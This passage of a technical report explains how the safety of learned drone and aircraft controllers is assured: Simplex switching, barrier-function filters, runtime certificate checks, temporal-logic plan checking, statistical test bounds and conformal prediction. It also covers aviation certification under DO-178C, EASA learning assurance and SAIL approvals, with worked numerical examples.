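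In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backups took control 109 times to avert a possible failure, and the untrusted controllers still flew more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Desai and colleagues found that each crash happened because the computer did not run the backup soon enough after the monitor triggered the switch. The proof assumes that the backup acts within one period, but the ordinary operating system used in the simulations did not guarantee that. The researchers expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes but had not yet tried one.

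### A backup that nobody has verified

Simplex needs a backup that provably keeps the drone in S. For a quadcopter in still air, braking to a hover may be enough, but an aircraft that has to keep moving among others needs something more complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by checking the backup's plans during flight. ("Black box" in their title means that the method uses no internal information about either controller.)

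At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a complete plan that ends somewhere the drone can safely remain. If the monitor finds the plan safe, the drone stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the drone follows the rest of the previously stored plan.

Suppose the drone is 11.5 metres from the wall, moves 1 metre per step and starts braking without delay when told to. The plan "continue for one step, then brake" would stop it half a metre short of the wall, so the monitor accepts the plan. One step later, at 10.5 metres, the same plan would end half a metre inside the wall, so the monitor rejects it and the drone carries out the stored instruction to brake. If the drone starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, then by induction the drone always has a safe plan stored,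 even if both controllers are faulty.

Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. Their backup was the ACAS Xu networks, whose advice can lead to collisions, as described earlier. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while the guarded system kept them 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the guarded system kept a minimum distance of 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500. The guard can also interfere less than the networks do. In a four-aircraft case that was safe either way, the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the guard allowed much more direct routes.

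These simulations assume that the monitor knows every aircraft's exact position and has a perfect model of its motion. The checks may also be too slow. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new strategy every two seconds. Faster code or several processors could make the checks fast enough. Until then, late checks would be safe but would keep the aircraft on their stored plans.

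### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching is abrupt, because the network has full control at one moment and none at the next. A control barrier function filter adjusts the network's command instead. It uses a function B of the state that is positive when the drone is safe, like the barrier functions described earlier, and limits how quickly B may fall. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, use the condition

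B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0,

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, B̈ is the rate at which Ḃ changes, and α₀ and α₁ are positive numbers that the engineers choose. The second derivative is there because a drone controls its acceleration, which affects its position only through its speed.

For the wall, let B be the distance d, let v be the speed towards the wall and a the acceleration towards it. Then Ḃ = −v and B̈ = −a. With α₁ = 2 and α₀ = 1, the condition becomes

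a ≤ d − 2v.

At 10 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the drone may accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared, so the filter leaves most commands unchanged. At 20 metres, the limit falls to zero. If the network commands a constant speed from there, the filter brakes the drone at no more than 3.7 metres per second squared, and the drone approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it. The filter acts earlier than the switching rule but brakes more gently.

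In three dimensions, many accelerations satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the network's command:

minimise |a − a_network|² subject to the condition.

If the network's command qualifies, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the network commands 3 metres per second squared forwards and 2 sideways, but the forward limit is −1, the filter changes the forward value to −1 and leaves the sideways value at 2. This calculation took Zhang and colleagues' filter 91 microseconds on average.

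The condition can also require more braking than the motors can deliver. If the drone comes around a corner at 10 metres per second and first sees the wall at 12 metres, the filter requires braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the motors can deliver only 5. No permitted command satisfies the condition, even though immediate full braking would stop the drone in 10 metres. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) examines how often this happens in simulation. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, combine all obstacles into a single barrier function and argue that the states without a valid command are negligible.

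### Filters on real and simulated quadrotors

Zhang and colleagues put their filter behind a neural network that flies a quadrotor from depth images, which record the distance at each pixel. They flew the quadrotor through simulated clutter 400 times for each entry in the table. A flight succeeds if the drone reaches the goal without colliding.

| Target speed (metres per second) | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
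|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The filter helps at every speed. More than half of the flights at 9 metres per second still failed, although the researchers say that the filter projects commands onto a "provably safe set". Some failures, especially at 3 metres per second, were probably drones that got stuck, because the network's commands are small at that speed and the filter's corrections can cancel the drone's forward progress. The guarantee covers only obstacles in the depth data, and the drone needs room to brake when an obstacle first appears. In a separate simulation with moving obstacles, 64 of 100 flights succeeded, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from the camera's blind spots.

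The same system did well on a real quadrotor flying an indoor course with four levels of clutter. All flights in the two easier layouts succeeded. In the two harder layouts, one flight in 20 failed at 5 metres per second and three in 20 failed at 7 metres per second. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a larger improvement from a lower starting point. Its learned policy completed 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a safety shield and about 20 of 36 with one.

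A filter that approves an acceleration still relies on another controller to produce it by tilting the drone. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a large requested acceleration can drive the drone to an angle that controller cannot handle. Their filter sets the thrust and the turning forces itself, which requires differentiating the barrier function four times. In 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided, but in 39 of them it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and never reached its goal.

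Liu and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor three times past nine fixed obstacles without a collision. Their results imply that, at its closest, the drone was at most about 5 millimetres outside the protected zone around an obstacle, not 5.5 centimetres as they calculate. Their barrier function is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius of the zone, and its lowest value was 0.003. The zone includes a safety margin, so the obstacle itself was further away. More importantly, a motion capture system with cameras around the room measured the drone's state 240 times a second, and the filter had the position of every obstacle in advance, so the drone sensed none of this with its own instruments.

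### A fighter jet and its pilot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a barrier-function guard on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, a modified F-16. Their guard mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

A computer finds h by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state and recording how close it would bring the aircraft to any limit. Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When h falls to zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. β sets how sharply control passes between the pilot and the backup. Because the simulation respects the limits of the controls, the guard avoids the simpler filter's problem of commanding more than the controls can deliver. An earlier version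 stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

In September 2024, the F-16 completed 14 test points in five flights, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The guard kept the jet above its altitude floor and inside its permitted airspace. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model. Near the floor, the guard intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bounced gently as control passed back and forth between the guard and the pilot. Singletary and colleagues tested the guard with a human pilot, but the method applies to a network in the same way. The limits were on height, position and g-force, which an aircraft can measure without interpreting an image.

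### Checking a certificate during flight

When the barrier function is itself a neural network, proving it valid can be as hard as any other proof in this report. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the barrier while the system runs instead of proving it for all states. Their monitor computes every state the system could reach within a short look-ahead. If none is unsafe, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it checks the barrier's conditions near the reachable part of its boundary and warns if they fail. Each check is quick because a ReLU network is linear within each combination of active units.

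They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 100 milliseconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full proof had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all the networks tested, even with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. However, its guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time, which an average can't show.

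The number of warnings depends heavily on the length of the look-ahead. For one barrier network that a full check had already shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 181 with a 20-second one. The longer look-ahead gives the backup more time, but it also produces warnings about states that the satellite might never have entered. Henzinger and colleagues add that even a correct warning may come too late if the system is already close to the edge of its safe region.

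### Checking a plan before take-off

Guards can also check what a drone intends to do. Suppose an operator asks a language model to plan an inspection of two towers, and the model returns a list of steps. Nobody can prove that the model will plan well for every request, but a program can easily check one finite list against written rules. Temporal logic is a suitable language for such rules. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, it extends ordinary logic with operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). The rules for this mission could be

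□ ¬NoFlyZone ∧ ◇ TowerA ∧ ◇ TowerB ∧ (¬TowerB U Clearance).

The drone must never enter the no-fly zone, must visit both towers, and must stay away from tower B until it has clearance. If the plan is "tower A, tower B, request clearance, return", the checker rejects it at the second step, and the language model can use that result to try again.

A related language, signal temporal logic, handles times and measured quantities, and also measures the margin by which a plan meets a rule. For the rule "stay at or below 120 metres for the next 600 seconds", this score is the smallest value of 120 − h during that time, where h is the drone's altitude in metres. A plan that peaks at 118 metres passes with a score of 2, so the operator can see that a gust lifting the drone 3 metres at its peak would break the rule.

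A guard on motion cannot replace these checks, since a drone can fly to the wrong bridge without hitting anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulation that a guard on a car's movements did not ensure that the car carried out its mission correctly when the high-level commands were faulty. SOTER's drone also had a guard for its route planner. The researchers planted bugs in the planner and had the guard check that the waypoints avoided every obstacle.

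The check can fail if the formula or the labels are wrong. Someone has to translate the operator's request into a formula, and if a language model also does this, it can repeat the misunderstanding that led to the bad plan. The checker also assumes that every label is true. In the emergency-landing attack described earlier, a sign lures the drone to a crowded roof. The rule "land only at sites on the approved list" would stop the landing if the roof is not on the list, but the rule "land only on empty roofs" would fail if the deceived model also decides which roofs are empty.

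### When the measured distance is wrong

The guards against collision share this dependence on labels, because "12 metres from the wall" is also a description that something has to supply. Suppose perception overstates the distance by 3 metres. The monitor reads 12 metres when the drone is really 9 metres away. The drone uses up 2 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 7, and it hits the wall at

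√(10² − 2 × 5 × 7) = √30 ≈ 5.5

metres per second. The barrier filter would brake earlier but aim for a stopping point 3 metres behind the wall's surface. Ignoring the reaction time, the drone would hit the wall at about 2.4 metres per second. If perception misses the wall entirely, neither guard acts at all.

Both proofs are correct, but each shows only that the drone is safe if the distance is right. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they trust the state estimators to be accurate within known bounds. They also assume fixed obstacles at known positions and no wind. If the guard takes its distance from the same network that steers the drone, one error affects both the steering and the guard, just when the guard would be most useful.

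### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to give the guard its own sensor, so that the distances it uses do not depend on a network's interpretation of an image. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built into PX4 that works directly from range measurements, without a map. Harms and colleagues equipped a quadrotor with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and tested their filter indoors and outdoors against a controller designed to crash the drone. Such a controller tests a guard more severely than a well-trained network would.

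Suppose a camera network and a rangefinder each miss one wall in 1,000, and the guard always uses the shorter of their two distances. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss only one wall in a million. But fog can blind both at once, so the rate at which both miss could be much closer to one in 1,000. The guard also reacts to false alarms from either sensor, so if each falsely reports a wall once an hour, the drone makes two unnecessary stops an hour. The drone also has to carry and power the extra sensor.

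Another remedy is a larger margin. If the distance is never overstated by more than 3 metres, the backup can take over at a measured 15 metres instead of 12, and the original proof applies again. This works only if the 3-metre bound is valid, and establishing such a bound was the central difficulty with perception contracts. The larger margin also slows the drone near anything it has to inspect. At a measured 5 metres from a girder, the drone could fly at up to 6.1 metres per second and still stop in time if the measurement were exact, but only 3.6 metres per second if the true distance might be 2 metres. At a measured 3 metres or less, it could not safely move towards the girder at all.

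A safety margin can prevent a collision, but too wide a margin can make flights fail. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot's learned barrier function briefly dropped below zero near a pedestrian, and a physical buffer built into the safe distance prevented contact. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a margin doubled to 0.4 metres instead of their barrier-based reward. It succeeded in 87% of simulated flights, compared with 92.5% for the original, because the wider margin closed off narrow passages. That experiment concerned training, but a guard with too wide a margin would block the same gaps in flight.

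The remaining option is a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if it looks too different. If the detector wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000, at 30 frames a second it would raise a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. Engineers could require five flagged frames in a row, but the four extra frames take 0.13 seconds, during which the drone flies another 1.3 metres towards the wall. False alarms also tend to come in runs, as perception errors do, so this requirement removes fewer of them than if they were independent. Ordinary objects can cause false alarms too, as umbrellas did with one of the alarms described earlier. The network can also estimate a wrong distance from a familiar-looking image, which this kind of detector is not designed to detect.

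An alarm is useful only if the drone can then do something safe. A quadcopter with satellite positioning can stop and hover. Under a bridge, where the signal is blocked and the drone works out its position from the camera, the backup needs the same images that triggered the alarm. The monitor then has to use data that may be wrong to choose between continuing with the network, hovering on inertial sensors that drift within seconds, and descending onto whatever is below. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that such decision logic may itself need machine learning, which could make it at least as hard to assure as the function it guards.

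## Statistical evidence from tests, and what aviation regulators accept

Engineers have to rely on tests when no proof covers a camera network or the logic for deciding when to distrust it. Tests need only the system's inputs and outputs. If engineers draw the test cases at random from the conditions the drone will meet, they can use the results to put a statistical upper bound on how often the system will fail, though they cannot show that a failure is impossible.

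### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each flight fails with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 1%, a run of 1,000 clean flights would have a chance of only about 1 in 23,000, so a team that has seen such a run can reasonably rule out 1%. For a 95% upper bound, the team rules out every p that would have given the run a chance below 5%. The boundary lies where

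(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand flights without a failure thus give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, or one failure in 333 flights. The 95% confidence level means that if many teams calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their drone's true failure rate.

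Liu and colleagues' barrier filter had no collisions in 300 simulated flights, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its collision rate in that simulator. Their three collision-free flights with a real quadrotor give an upper bound of 63% (from the exact formula, since the approximation is poor for so few trials). Failures raise the bound, but it can still be calculated. For a large number of flights, n, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

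The same calculation applies to flight hours. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of flying T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so the bound is 3/T. Aviation's usual target for failures that could destroy a large aircraft is one per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. A thousand drones flying day and night would need 340 years. To demonstrate one failure per 10,000 hours, the same fleet would need 30 hours. In either case, the hours count only for the software version that flew them, so strictly the count restarts if the team retrains the network.

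The weakest assumption is that flights fail independently. The same glare can make several flights fail, just as it can cause errors in successive frames. Suppose a team flies 100 times on each of ten days, and the day's weather alone decides whether the camera network fails. The team then has ten independent trials instead of 1,000, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 26%.

The test flights must also resemble the flights in service. Suppose 1% of a team's test flights face a low sun, and the drone fails in a fifth of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.2%, so the team could fly 1,000 tests without seeing a failure. A customer who flies only towards the evening sun would see a failure in one flight out of five on average.

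### An error bound from 99 measurements

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. The bound shows how far a controller can rely on an estimate, which a failure count does not. Suppose a team measures the size of 99 errors in a drone's height estimates, called calibration errors, and sorts them from smallest to largest. If these errors and the next one arise under the same conditions, and the order in which they occur carries no information, the next error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. If that calibration error is 0.285 metres, the true height is within 0.285 metres of the estimate with 95% probability.

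For n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but a strong guarantee needs a lot of data. With 99 measured errors, the largest one gives a 99% bound. A finite 99.9% bound needs at least 999 errors, and a miss rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

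At 30 estimates a second, a 95% error bound fails 1.5 times a second on average. Engineers can instead bound the largest error in a whole flight. They record the largest error in each of 99 flights and use the 95th smallest of these as the bound, which covers every estimate in the next flight with 95% probability. This bound is wider, but it holds however the errors within a flight depend on one another, as long as the flights are comparable.

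The guarantee is also an average across conditions. If nine tenths of the estimates come from daylight and one tenth from dusk, a bound that holds for 99% of the daylight estimates and only 59% of the dusk estimates still reaches 95% overall. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets too, so for a particular set of 99 errors, the true share of estimates within the bound typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

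Changed conditions are a more serious problem. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) notes that conformal safety guarantees collapse when the conditions in service differ from those in the data. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 metres, which gives the 0.285-metre bound described above. If a low sun then adds 0.4 metres to every estimate, the errors run from 0.1 to 0.7 metres. Only 31% of them are within the bound, and the calculation does not detect the change.

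A robust version of the method widens the bound in advance. If no event's probability changes by more than 4 percentage points under the new conditions, the largest of the 99 errors still covers at least 95% of estimates, down from 99%. Rahaman uses a diffusion model, a network that generates artificial samples, to represent new surroundings, and uses the robust method to allow for the difference between generated and real data. The resulting plans were safe under several kinds of change in a simulator. For a camera, someone would have to justify the 4-point limit, but in the low-sun example the chance of an error above 0.3 metres rises from zero to 67%.

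A guard like those in the previous section can use these bounds. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. For each image, perception returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the guard permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. But this guarantee covers only one step. If each set contains the true state with 95% probability and misses are independent, 30 sets in a row all contain it only 21% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chance of any miss in 30 steps is at most 3%, whether or not the misses are independent. But the higher probability requires larger sets, so the guard permits fewer actions. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also uses conformal prediction during flight, in a monitor that compares the current situation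 with the most similar past cases.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random test flights are easy. Suppose a drone hits a girder only when the gap it flies through is between 2.00 and 2.05 metres wide and the sun is between 3 and 4 degrees above the horizon. If gaps range evenly from 2 to 7 metres and sun angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the collision happens in one flight out of 9,000 on average. After 3,000 random simulated flights, there is a 72% chance that the team has not seen it.

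A failure search uses each result to choose the next test. It scores every flight, for example by the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, and changes the conditions to lower the score. If narrowing the gap from 6 to 4 metres reduces the drone's distance from the girder from 2 metres to 1 metre, the search might try a 3-metre gap next, and could find the collision within dozens of flights. The ICST drone-testing competition sets entrants a problem of this kind.

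This only works if the score changes as the system approaches failure. A camera network might locate the girder perfectly with the sun at 4.1 degrees and miss it completely at 3.9. The score then stays flat until the failure, and the search does no better than guessing. The planted violations in the SoundnessBench networks show that a network can pass an intensive search and still be faulty.

A search also does not measure how often a drone fails, because it deliberately chooses dangerous flights instead of a random sample of those in service. Finding 40 crashes in 200 flights does not mean the crash rate in service is 20%, and if the search finds none, the bound of 3/200 does not apply.

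Ordinary simulation is enough to find frequent failures. SOTER's guarded drone crashed 34 times in 104 simulated hours, which revealed that the backup sometimes started too late. If the fault had been a thousand times rarer, there would have been about a 97% chance of seeing no crash in those 104 hours. The team could then have claimed only that the drone crashes less than once every 35 hours.

Rare-event simulation is a way to estimate such rates without waiting for the failures. One form, importance sampling, makes the dangerous condition common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose lens flare occurs in one flight out of 10,000, and the drone crashes only in flare. A team simulates 1,000 flights, all with flare, and sees 200 crashes. The estimated rate is

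200/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.00002,

or one crash in 50,000 flights, with a standard error of about 6%. In ordinary simulation, the team would have had to wait 50,000 flights on average for a single crash. In the general form, each simulated crash counts with a weight equal to how likely its conditions are in service, divided by how likely they were in the simulation.

Another form, called splitting, breaks a crash into stages. If one flight in ten comes within 5 metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within 4 metres, and so on through six stages to contact, the crash rate is one in a million. The simulator saves the drone's state whenever a flight reaches a stage and starts many new flights from there. With 1,000 flights per stage, splitting can estimate the crash rate from 6,000 partial flights, whereas it would take about a million complete flights to produce one crash without it.

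Simulator errors affect both estimates, and importance sampling also depends on the assumed frequency of flare. If flare actually occurs in one flight out of 500, the drone crashes 20 times as often as calculated. A team that simulates only flare also learns nothing about crashes in rain.

### Tracing each line of code to a requirement

Aviation faced the billion-hour problem long before neural networks, because nobody can test conventional flight software for that long either. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore requires evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate. The amount of evidence depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The table compares DO-178C's levels with the usual failure targets for large-aircraft systems.

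| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual target, failures per flight hour | Clean hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Much of the evidence consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. The requirement "the target height never exceeds 120 metres" is traced to the if-statement from the start of this report and to tests of it, such as requests for 80 and 150 metres. Engineers must also be able to trace code back to a requirement. Suppose a programmer has left in a branch that ignores the limit when the request is exactly 999. No test written from the requirement would run that branch. A coverage tool, which records the parts of the code that the tests have run, would show that the branch was never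 run, and the engineers would have to justify it or delete it.

Neither measuring test coverage nor tracing code to requirements works on a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If training has produced a bad response to one rare pattern, that response is spread across the weights and won't show up as an unused line of code. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that tracing loses its purpose because no layer, weight or line of the network's code represents a design choice made to meet a particular requirement.

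DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The method has to be sound, and the developers have to justify every assumption. Engineers can justify the braking deceleration assumed in the height-limit proof, but they can't yet justify the perception surrogates used in proofs about cameras.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. It aims to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained network meets its requirements and copes with new and slightly altered inputs. Much of the scrutiny moves from the code to the data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that the training and test data are complete, correctly labelled and representative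 of the conditions in which the system will operate. They must record how they produced each version of the network, measure its performance on separate data, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on inputs it has not seen. They must also show that converting the network for the flight computer does not degrade it, a check that would catch the rounding faults described earlier.

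Developers still lack a definition of an obstacle, so they use labelled examples instead and argue that the examples are correct and numerous enough. That argument can help an auditor find gaps in the data. If the drone is meant to fly in fog and the data contain no fog, the auditor can see this from the records, whereas a thousand flights without incident in sunshine would not reveal it.

Under the guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, EASA initially accepts no learned component at level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions. At lower levels, it accepts only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, which excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning. A drone's camera network could qualify only if the safety assessment showed that its errors have limited consequences, for example because an independent guard would prevent a collision.

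### Where regulators have used proofs

In April 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint study of formal methods for learning assurance. They tested the methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods and supporting statistics provided concrete evidence about the network's robustness, stability and intended behaviour, and could help to meet several of the agency's certification objectives. Cofer lists the properties checked, including monotonicity, which requires the output to move in only one direction as an input grows. For example, an engineer might require that greater wear never lengthens a bearing's predicted life.

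EASA said the main challenge was the size of the networks that the tools could handle. Verifiers have improved much since then, as the competition results show, but Ladner and colleagues still described neural network verification as an open problem in 2026. The bearing study also did not require defining what an image shows, because its requirements concern wear and remaining life. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022. MLEAP's test cases included drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu and visual inspection for maintenance.

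Cofer's slides describe two possible starting points for certification. At level D, engineers can test a network against its requirements without examining its internals, much as they do with other software at that level. At higher levels, he proposed starting with networks that have a few numerical inputs with known limits, and he explicitly excluded images. Developers would have to justify the claim that these networks have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematics or extremely dense testing. In one such analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, the verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found cases in which the aircraft does not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

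The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began at level D, with a small network built by Collins that suggests a fuel-efficient or otherwise optimal cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing rules, and recorded this in an approved document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual standards were not relaxed for the network.

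This network has an advantage that a camera network lacks. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins describes how to use such a reference to obtain a proved error bound instead of a statistical one. Engineers divide the input space into regions and ask a verifier to prove, for each, that the network's error stays below a threshold. Let f be the reference, N the network and c the centre of a region. One way to do this uses

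|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x) − f(c)| + |f(c) − f(x)|.

Suppose the verifier proves that, throughout a region, the network's output is within 0.08 of the value of f at the region's centre. If f itself varies by at most 0.02 from that value, the network's error is at most 0.1 everywhere in the region, including between the training examples. If the bound is too loose, the engineers divide the region into smaller ones. Three inputs with 100 intervals each give a million regions to check. Even a tiny colour image has 3,072 input values, which would give far too many regions to check, and there is also no f to compare the network's output with.

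### Rules that are still in draft

EASA's binding rules are at an early stage. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

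The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A drone that inspects a bridge with nobody ready to intervene belongs to a higher category, which EASA (2026) calls Level 3, or advanced automation. In June 2026, the agency released draft guidance that also covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The draft discusses what developers might have to show, but it is not a rule.

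The industry standard for machine learning is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint AI committee in 2019. Its standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, would apply to drones as well as crewed aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

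Its first edition will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. The committee does not expect to finish its analysis of reinforcement learning until mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA has reservations about the draft because it concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the finished product. The FAA wants measurable requirements for the network itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that error, and how much the output changes when the input changes.

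### What the SAIL III approvals cover

Regulators often use another process for small drones, assessing the planned operation together with the aircraft. The widely used SORA method takes into account whom a falling drone could hit and how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. It assigns the operation a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. Higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone, its operator and its maintenance.

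Two companies announced SAIL III approvals in July 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority certified the delivery company Manna's aircraft. This certificate is separate from Manna's earlier permission to conduct advanced operations, according to the company's statement in sUAS News' *Manna Becomes First to Receive a SAIL III Mark Certificate* (2026). Because the aircraft has already been assessed, the regulator can concentrate on where and how Manna proposes to fly. In Australia, Carbonix received SAIL III certification for a long-range drone, then permission to inspect gas pipelines beyond the pilot's sight across an area about the size of Belgium. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Carbonix achieves SAIL III drone certification* (2026), the company had to show that the drone's structure, propulsion, avionics and communications were reliable, as were its manufacturing, supply chain,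 maintenance procedures and operating documents.

Neither announcement mentions a neural network or any other learned function. The drones' avionics may still include one, but the announcements are not evidence that either regulator has examined and accepted a learned perception system, so they are not a precedent for doing so.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much where a drone flies. Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours and endangers anyone within an area of 100 square metres. Over land with one person per square kilometre, it would hit someone about once in 10 million hours. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would hit someone about once in 2,000 hours. To make the city flights as safe as the rural ones, the operator would have to reduce crashes to one in 5 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 15 million hours without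 a crash, compared with 3,000 for the rural drone.

In principle, a drone with a learned camera network could use the same argument, because the calculation includes crashes from any cause. A small company could fly three thousand hours, but the flights would have to include the light, weather and structures the drone will encounter in service. A drone inspecting a busy road bridge has traffic below it, so its operator would need far more evidence or have to close the road.
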